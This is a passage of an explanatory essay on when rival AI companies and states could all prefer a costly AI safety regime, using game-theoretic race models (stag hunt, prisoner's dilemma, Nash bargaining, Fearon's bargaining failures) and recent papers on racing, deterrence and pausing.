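# When All Major AI Developers and States Can Prefer a Costly Safety Regime

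## What it takes for every powerful actor to prefer a costly safety regime

A safety regime for artificial intelligence is a set of shared limits on AI development that reduces danger by giving up some capability or speed. The limits can come from national law, a treaty, or rivals who hold back because they see each other doing so. One candidate is pacing, which means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up. Its opposite is racing, which means developing AI at full speed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

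Governments face the same problem. Even if everyone agrees that a slower path would be better for the world, each company and state will still want to know how the regime affects its own position. Economists and international relations scholars studied this problem long before AI, mostly in work on war and arms control, and their tools carry over fairly well.

### Who would have to agree, and what they would give up

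The list of actors is short. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) observes that cooperation on safety depends on a few key decision-makers, because few countries develop frontier AI and most only use it. A short list makes negotiation easier, but it also means that each signatory has a lot to lose.

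A member's safety cost is the share of AI's value that it gives up, through delay or missing capability, by keeping to the regime. For a company, that means lost revenue and rank. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the company bears this cost alone while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from safer AI, which tempts each company to let others bear it. For a state, the loss is strategic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans) could attain global dominance, and quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" How much a state puts at stake by slowing down depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much more an actor gains by reaching decisive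 AI first than by coming second.

Rendall and colleagues weigh three dangers of racing against the hope of winning: a rival may overtake, the race may lead to war, and humans may lose control of the systems they build. Loss of control would hurt the winner as badly as the loser. Without some danger that also threatens the winner, a company or state that expected to win would have little selfish reason to hold back.

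### Three tests

The statement that a regime "would be better for everyone" can express any of three claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

The least demanding claim is that the regime creates value overall, meaning that the total the actors expect under it is greater than the total they expect from racing. This is true if the danger avoided is worth more than the safety cost, but it doesn't determine how the added value is divided among the actors.

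The participation condition requires each actor to expect at least as much inside the regime as from its outside option, which is what it would get if there were no regime or if it stayed out. When every actor meets the condition and at least one does strictly better, the regime is a Pareto improvement on racing. A regime can raise the total payoff and still fail the condition, for instance if the leading actor loses and the laggard gains. A side payment (money, technology, access or a concession on another issue) may then make joining worthwhile for the leader.

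A regime is self-enforcing if no member gains by breaking it, given how the others would respond. Actors can sincerely prefer a regime to racing, sign it, and then each find that cheating would benefit them even more.

The literature conflates these claims. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that universal restraint Pareto-dominates universal acceleration, because careful development lowers the risks, governance gets time to develop and the benefits of AI still arrive. These are reasons to think the total payoff rises. The paper grants that an individual state might, in hindsight, have preferred to win hegemony, but answers that all states prefer coordinated restraint to a race with uncertain winners. This asserts the participation condition for every state at once. The condition may well hold for states that are unsure of winning, but the claim needs a separate argument for states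 that rate their chances highly.

The condition is also hard to check, because an outside option is a forecast of how the race would go. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who expects a crash gains from agreeing to toss a coin over who swerves, but a driver who is confident that the other will give way loses from it. The paper looks for binding joint commitments that benefit both players whatever they believed beforehand. Such a commitment replaces the game with another of the same structure in which every outcome is better for both players than its counterpart in the original. In an AI race, a measure that made every outcome less dangerous without changing the odds of winning would come close to this.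 A regime that also pulled the leader back towards the laggard would not, because whether each actor gained would still depend on its forecast of the race.

### Two games that differ in one number

In the simplest models of a race, each of two rivals chooses either to restrain itself or to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses such a model for a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In each cell of the table below, rival A's payoff comes first.

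| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 10 by doing the same and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A's best choice is therefore to do whatever B does. The game has two Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by switching alone. Either both show restraint or both race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each side prefers restraint if the other shows it, and races only out of fear that the other will race.

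Now raise the payoff of a lone racer from 2 to 12.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B now each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 10 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which dates from work at the research organisation RAND in the 1950s. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) opens with it.

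Mutual restraint beats mutual racing by the same margin in both tables, so it creates the same value and meets the participation condition equally well. The tables differ only in whether restraint is self-enforcing, which depends on what an actor gets by racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman argue that this payoff is low. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, they say, then trying to get it may provoke an attack by rivals, the developer may lose control of the system, and the few people who do control it could overthrow their own country's political order. Someone who thinks those dangers are manageable will assign a high payoff and get a prisoner's dilemma, and game theory cannot determine which estimate is right.

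A trust dilemma can also end badly. Katzke and Futerman imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. If the government considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it builds. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, better information about China's intentions could change that decision.

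### Bargaining over the terms

Two-by-two tables leave out bargaining, which takes up most of the time in real diplomacy. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argues that there are almost always many ways to write a treaty, and that states have to bargain over which version to adopt before they face the problem of enforcing it. If states expect to deal with one another for a long time, a treaty can be easier to enforce but harder to agree on. The threat of retaliation makes cheating less attractive, but the terms also matter for longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones, and in the case of AI the race continues while they do.

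The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for where such bargaining should end. Write x and y for what the two sides get from an agreement, and a and b for their outside options. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, at least as good for each side as its outside option, that maximises

(x − a) × (y − b).

Nash derived this product from a few axioms, including that the parties never settle for one agreement when both would prefer another, and that the rule treats identical bargainers identically. If the two sides can divide a total T freely, each gets its outside option plus half of what the deal adds. The side with outside option a gets x = a + (T − a − b)/2, where b is the other side's outside option, so the side with the stronger outside option gets more.

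With everything else fixed, an actor that raises its outside option by 10 before the talks gets 5 more from the settlement. So AI companies and states that expect a regime some day have a reason to race until it arrives.

### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account of why bargains fail. War destroys value, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they are dividing $100. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. An AI race resembles war in that the danger it adds destroys value the rivals could have divided. The puzzle, in both cases, is why rivals would still fail to agree on a settlement.

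One reason is that each side has private information and a motive to misstate it. If both sides are certain of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They could in principle share what they know, but a state that admits weakness gets worse terms, and one that explains its strength may lose the advantage. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had the better information, but Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. This problem may be worse for AI than for armies. AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of its capabilities are often inaccurate, so rivals are likely to reach different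 conclusions about who is ahead.

Inability to commit is a separate obstacle that remains even when both sides have complete information. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise peace. Repeated interaction does not help, because the victim cannot retaliate later. Formally, no peaceful deal is self-enforcing once the advantage of striking first, measured as the difference it makes to a side's chance of winning, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common, and finds no leaders reasoning that way even in July 1914. More often, a first-strike advantage just narrows the range of workable deals. A permanent lead in AI, if one is possible, would put rivals in a position closer to that of the gunslingers. The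 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both obstacles to AI and considers the commitment problem the larger contributor to the risk of a pre-emptive war.

The remaining obstacle is a stake that cannot be divided, such as the Spanish throne, whose succession was the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this the least convincing explanation for war, because states can offer side payments, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that, because fighting is costly, there is some agreement both sides prefer to war even when the stake is indivisible, but they cannot commit to abide by it. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and advanced AI gives the example of two countries that let a trusted war simulator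 decide who gets a territory. Both avoid the cost of war, provided the loser hands the territory over.

Most of the gains from coming first in AI can be shared, including money, medicines, and access to the systems themselves, even though first place initially looks like a prize only one actor can hold. The runner-up needs the winner to promise to share these gains, but it can rely on that promise only to the extent that it can enforce it afterwards.

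### A worked example

The figures that follow are pure invention. They show how the tests come apart, and nothing about the real size of the danger.

In a simple example, two equal rivals are developing AI, and the winner gets 100 while the loser gets 20. The assumption that the loser keeps anything is contestable. One argument for it is Fearon's contention, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that artificial general intelligence will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. A loser that can still deter an attack has something left to bargain with. Anyone who expects the winner to dominate completely would use a smaller number for the loser.

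Racing carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe worth 0 to both. The regime cuts that risk to 5% and costs 10% of all value. Each side has an even chance of coming first, with or without the regime, so the prize is worth 60 on average (half of 100 plus half of 20). That gives each side:

- from racing, 0.80 × 60 = 48
- under the regime, 0.95 × 0.90 × 60 = 51.3

Together the rivals have 102.6 under the regime and 96 without it, so the regime creates value. With an equal split, each gets 3.3 more than its outside option, so each would join. The Nash bargaining solution also gives an equal split, because the outside options are the same.

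With a safety cost of c, each side expects 0.95 × (1 − c) × 60 from the regime. This equals 48 when 1 − c is 0.80/0.95, so the highest safety cost each side would accept is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 15.8%. For equal rivals whose odds the regime leaves unchanged, this limit depends only on the two risks, not on the size of the prize.

Even so, the bargain can fail if each side is privately confident of winning. Suppose each believes it has a 60% chance of winning an open race. Both still prefer a regime that leaves the odds unchanged, because the odds affect both options equally and 0.95 × 0.90 is greater than 0.80. But a regime that evens out the odds, perhaps by making the rivals share results, is worth 51.3 to each side, while each values racing at 0.80 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) = 54.4. Both therefore refuse, although their beliefs cannot both be right. Any belief above about 55% is enough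 to make a side refuse.

Suppose they sign anyway, and one side then races in secret while the other keeps its word. The cheat wins 90% of the time. With one side racing instead of two, put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. The cheat expects

0.85 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.85 × 92 = 78.2.

The honest side wins only 10% of the time and still pays the safety cost, which leaves it with 0.85 × 0.90 × 28, or about 21.4. With A's payoff again first, the whole game looks like this:

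| | B keeps to the regime | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the regime | 51.3, 51.3 | 21.4, 78.2 |
| A races | 78.2, 21.4 | 48, 48 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer the regime to racing, but it is not self-enforcing because each side could gain more by cheating in secret. The regime adds 3.3 to what each side would get from racing, while successful cheating adds another 26.9. If the rival saw the breach at once, it would race too, and the cheater's payoff would fall back to 48. The probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends on these same payoffs.

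The gap between preferring restraint and keeping to it also appears in an experiment with human players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which pairs of players, each representing a company, chose between safe and unsafe development each round. Unsafe development moves a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and pays more in every round, whatever the opponent does. Whoever is ahead at the end gets a prize of 100. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of a setback rises with the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to a fixed maximum.

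Suppose first that every player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players expect 59 each. Two unsafe players expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping the setback, so two safe players do better once the maximum risk passes about 13%. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one expects 121.6, multiplied by that same chance, so mutual safety becomes an equilibrium only at a risk of about 51.5%. Below 13% there is no dilemma, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, which game theorists call deadlock. Between 13% and 51.5% the players are in a prisoner's dilemma, and from there to about 92% they are in a trust dilemma. Above 92%, safety is the better choice whatever the opponent does. The order of these situations is more useful than the thresholds, which do not carry over to a real AI race because the setback strikes only the winner, while a catastrophe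 would strike both sides.

The 338 people in the analysis played for small cash bonuses. They chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han also measured the players' risk preferences with a separate set of gambles, but these did not predict their choices. The most reliable predictor in the data was the opponent's previous move. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round.

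Always developing safely does badly in this game, even in theory. A rival can make one unsafe move at the start, then copy the other player's safe moves and win by half a step at almost no risk. In the theoretical model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to their results, only one of the four strategies they considered is stable when the maximum risk is 90%. A player using it starts with safe development and then copies the opponent's last move.

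## The view that racing is each actor's best choice

Many writers on AI policy think that slowing down is a mistake whatever the other side does. If they are right, no safety regime is self-enforcing. Some also doubt that a regime could suit everyone even if all complied, because the likely winner of the race would give up too much. That doubt is much harder to defend, since even the players in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

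### The argument from a permanent lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive and might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles.

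The lead also has to last. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the usual mechanism, in which one group automates AI research, its systems speed up work on their successors, and a small initial lead grows rapidly. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to a 2014 book, which defines it as an edge sufficient for "complete world domination". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release.

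Aschenbrenner therefore thinks a safety treaty "seems fanciful". Governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Each would be tempted to abandon the treaty and race ahead, and would expect its rivals to be tempted too. Aschenbrenner takes the dangers of AI seriously, and argues that a country needs a lead to have time for caution. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety work at a critical moment, while a country two months ahead could not. He concludes that the United States should first win, then use its position to enforce safety norms on everyone else.

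James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2025 that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes this line to dispute it. The same reasoning applies between companies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another critical essay, lists DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the rivals who, in this argument, will build AI if "we" don't, though it emphasises China.

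Pethokoukis's complaint about delayed innovation would carry weight even if there were no rival. Aschenbrenner thinks that growth could reach tens of percent a year once robots can do all physical work, so each year of delay would forfeit a great deal of income. Delay would also bring new medicines too late for some people. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives a sense of how much reducing the risk is worth. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. By that measure, even an expensive delay could be worthwhile for society as a whole. But a country that pauses alone bears all the losses from its delay and may gain very little safety if its rivals carry on.

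### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the first formal model of this problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

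Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level, each wins 1/n of the time. A team that shaves a small amount ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. Against this, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the cost balance when

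s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. So teams take more care when capability counts for more than corner-cutting (a high μ), and less when there are more of them or they hate each other more.

Knowing more about the race makes it more dangerous. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows every team's |
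|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to compensate. When every capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is limited to its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1, a team that leads by half a unit accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and a team that leads by a full unit accepts none.

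This formula expresses Aschenbrenner's point that a lead allows more safety. In the model, however, teams get their capabilities at random. A real country has to build its lead, and a rival that sees it trying will speed up too. Lower enmity helps whichever team is ahead. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the two-team risks drop from 33% and 42% to 19% and 23%.

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

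### How a shared loss can drop out of the decision

Fear of disaster still buys some safety in that model, because a team that wins carelessly may destroy its own prize. A paper that first appeared in December 2025 removes even this restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two sides that are each able to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a value V, of which the other side gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side D. The expected payoffs are:

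- for the first to deploy, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other side, SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a side compares going first with coming second.

As an invented example, suppose V is 30, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100, and the second side gets no benefit. Going first yields 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and coming second yields −20, so going first is better by 14. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −186 and −200, and the difference is still 14.

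Going first beats coming second once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which is 12.5 here, but it has a positive expected value only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, where rational actors deploy a system that they expect to make them worse off. A bigger potential catastrophe widens the region. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper threshold from 37.5 to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged. Tan infers that a warning shot, meaning a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise both sides' estimates of D, which does not affect whether going first beats coming second.

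If each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, D again affects the calculation, and a larger D strengthens the incentive to race. Going first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to D multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. For an actor that believes its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, the premium is 10 when D is 100 and 100 when D is 1,000. The actors most worried about catastrophe would have the most reason to hurry. But an actor that considered its rival more careful would have a negative premium, and a larger D would give it more reason to wait.

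The cancellation also needs a rival who will deploy regardless. Only then does the side that waits face the same risk of catastrophe as the side that acts. Tan makes this assumption openly, on the grounds that the model describes a race already under way. It is easy to see what happens without it. Say that each side gets 0 for as long as both wait, and that if both try to deploy, a coin toss decides who is first. With the numbers above and A's payoff first, the game becomes:

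| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −20, −6 |
| A deploys | −6, −20 | −13, −13 |

This is a trust dilemma, so neither side gains by deploying while the other waits. If V rises above 37.5, a side does gain by deploying alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Above 62.5, both sides do better if both deploy than if both wait, so there is no dilemma.

Tan's result also depends on the assumption that second place is worth nothing. If the second side could count on 40% of the value, the suicide region in this example would disappear. And if a catastrophe hurt whoever deployed first more than it hurt the other side, part of the loss would remain after the subtraction.

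### Two countries, and many companies

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which both countries choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

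A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and its cost is c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, mutual caution is also an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and here it has the structure of a trust dilemma. For prizes of 100 and 20, with the cautious country winning 10% of the time, the gain is 0.4 × 80 = 32. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 20 and a trust dilemma if it is 40.

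Even with a loss of 400, accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates. The first racer already creates all the danger, so the second adds none and regains an even chance of winning. As in Tan's model, the shared loss is the same whether or not the second country races, so it cancels out of the comparison. It would not fully cancel if two racers were more dangerous than one, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave to future work. A country would then join the race only if the 32 it gained exceeded its loss from the extra danger.

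Companies face a similar problem, and there are more of them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in doom. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

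In the model, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to Tan's suicide region, except that here it depends on the number of firms. The critical size also matters for plans to slow the race by rationing computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical size, and extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms.

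Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may lead its rivals to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. They do not conclude that firms would reject a regime. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about a firm acting alone. In Gan's model, modest restraint by one of three labs makes the others slow down only if the winner's prize is more than three times what each lab keeps just by surviving. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

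### What the results depend on

Gan's model gives the best test of how much of the racing comes from the prize. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and one lab wins a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win the earlier it arrives. When three labs are racing, each would accept one more month of delay only if it cut the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 8.3 percentage points. Of that, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize, 0.50 from each lab ignoring the harm it does to the others, and 0.25 from impatience.

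If a lottery awarded the prize instead, so that speed no longer helped, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. A common rule for all three labs would bring it to 6%. These figures are more precise than the evidence supports. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, which makes the contest a large factor from the start. The drop in risk credited to removing the contest also depends on the order of the steps. If each lab first takes full account of the harm its own research does, the risk falls to 33% with the contest still in place. Still, it is clear enough that removing the contest lowers the risk. This bears on the complaint about delayed benefits, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, impatience explains very little of the racing.

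Much therefore depends on whether the prize goes to one winner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Military advantage could also be less concentrated. OpenAI notes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. If the runner-up can catch up by copying, or can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, the advantage of finishing first shrinks, and a smaller shared danger is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

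The assumption that each country chooses only once matters just as much. In a second version of the RAND model, countries choose their pace in each round until AGI arrives. Each can adopt a grim trigger, keeping to the baseline until the other accelerates and then accelerating for good. Suppose the gain is 32 and the cost is 20, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given round, and progress before AGI brings the same benefits at either pace. A country that accelerates first then has an advantage for only one round, which is worth 3.2, but still brings on the full cost of 20. Restraint holds until the chance of AGI arriving within a single round passes 62.5%. It is harder to sustain if faster work also brings greater benefits before AGI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also lets firms choose a speed at every date, and finds that evenly matched firms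 pause when AI is slightly ahead of safety research but race when it is far ahead.

A grim trigger works only if the countries can see each other accelerate. Abraham and colleagues have in mind checks on whether a rival is keeping its word. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information adds danger, but the teams in Armstrong's model learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by adjusting their own risks. Tan expects monitoring to reduce the danger in some cases and increase it in others. Proof that a rival is years from deploying would let the leading country take its time, but proof that the rival is about to deploy could push a country that is behind into releasing an unsafe system first.

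These points don't refute the further claim that the likely winner would refuse even a regime that everyone kept to. In the version of the *Racing to the Precipice* model where all capabilities are public, the leading team is certain to win and would gain from a safety rule. If it is half a unit ahead and e is 1, it expects 0.5 from the race. If a rule forced every team to full safety, it would still win, and would expect 1. The losing teams would be no worse off, and they would also gain if e were between 0.5 and 1. But a real regime, unlike this rule, may change the teams' ranking and impose other burdens.

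With prizes of 100 and 20, a country that has a 90% chance of winning expects 92 from the race, before subtracting the danger. A regime that evened the odds would be worth 60 to it, so it would refuse unless escaping the danger was worth more than 32 plus whatever it lost through delay. A regime that left the odds alone would avoid this problem, but Aschenbrenner objects that the odds would change under a treaty, because China could break out and overtake.

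## The view that shared danger makes restraint self-interested

Several writers argue that a state racing alone would endanger itself so much that, on purely selfish grounds, it would do better to hold back as long as its rival did too. Their argument challenges Aschenbrenner's worry that China could break out of a treaty, because that worry assumes China would gain by doing so. If the race is a trust dilemma, the payoffs already favour restraint, and the two sides only need enough confidence in each other. That would answer Tan's objection that voluntary pauses fail because they leave the payoffs of the race unchanged.

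### Turning the case for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They then examine what else those assumptions imply.

A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up, or see the danger coming and interfere. But a sudden leap leaves developers very little time to learn how to control the system and gives rivals a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds.

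Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to beat. The project might stay secret, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win and so see no need to attack. That implies a race so close that nobody has time for safety, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead in order to have that time.

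The prediction of war is the most doubtful part. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, though they think an attack becomes more likely if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. Fear of war may therefore restrain governments only late in the race. A government that dismisses superintelligence also won't fear losing control of it.

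Katzke and Futerman also argue that an agreement could hold even if verification were far from perfect. In their table, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A side that believes its rival will show restraint with probability p therefore expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better when p is above 1/9, so even a side that was 85% sure its rival was cheating would keep to the agreement.

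That figure depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for the side left behind. Anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should make that payoff much lower. At −100, restraint is the better choice only if p is above about 93%. The game is still a trust dilemma, but restraint now requires a great deal of trust. Katzke and Futerman are right that a wider gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing lowers the confidence needed. But a larger loss from misplaced trust raises it, and that loss grows with the same military advantage that makes the race so dangerous.

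### How much winning would be worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would dominate. Suppose AI passes through a series of capability levels. A country at level 15 may be helpless against one at level 30, but a country at level 29 may not be. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead, which is hard to keep because rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. The paper rates AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at two to three on a five-level scale, where five means holding off the best-resourced state hackers. A desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself might still open up a large lead, but humans would then be more likely to lose control, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

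If a lead of a few months isn't decisive in a race, a few months of secret cheating under a safety regime wouldn't be decisive either.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their argument as four versions of the same game. Only the order of the payoffs is supposed to matter.

| What the payoffs take into account | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
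| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game in the top two rows is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy once lone racing is worth no more than mutual restraint. But racing is still weakly dominant. It does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so a player with any doubt about its rival would race. The game becomes a trust dilemma only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Lowering the value of lone racing slightly below 3 would have had the same effect, so a reader who is more persuaded than they are by their doubts about winning can do without the increase to 5. Any other reader has to accept that increase, which includes a lower risk of war and other gains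 from cooperation, such as joint safety research. Two hostile states that merely paused might not get those gains.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. In 2025 they saw little sign that a race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China was not obviously racing to superintelligence. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which a country committed to racing would be unlikely to do.

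These arguments do not apply to a government that cares mainly about rank. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a coefficient of rivalry. If safety work slows development, a country that pauses alone always loses by that measure, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. But the measure omits the risk of catastrophe, which might make restraint worthwhile.

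### A model of when a pause is stable

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include both the rivalry and the catastrophe, and work out how bad the catastrophe has to be. In their model two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard. It is 0 for equal rivals.
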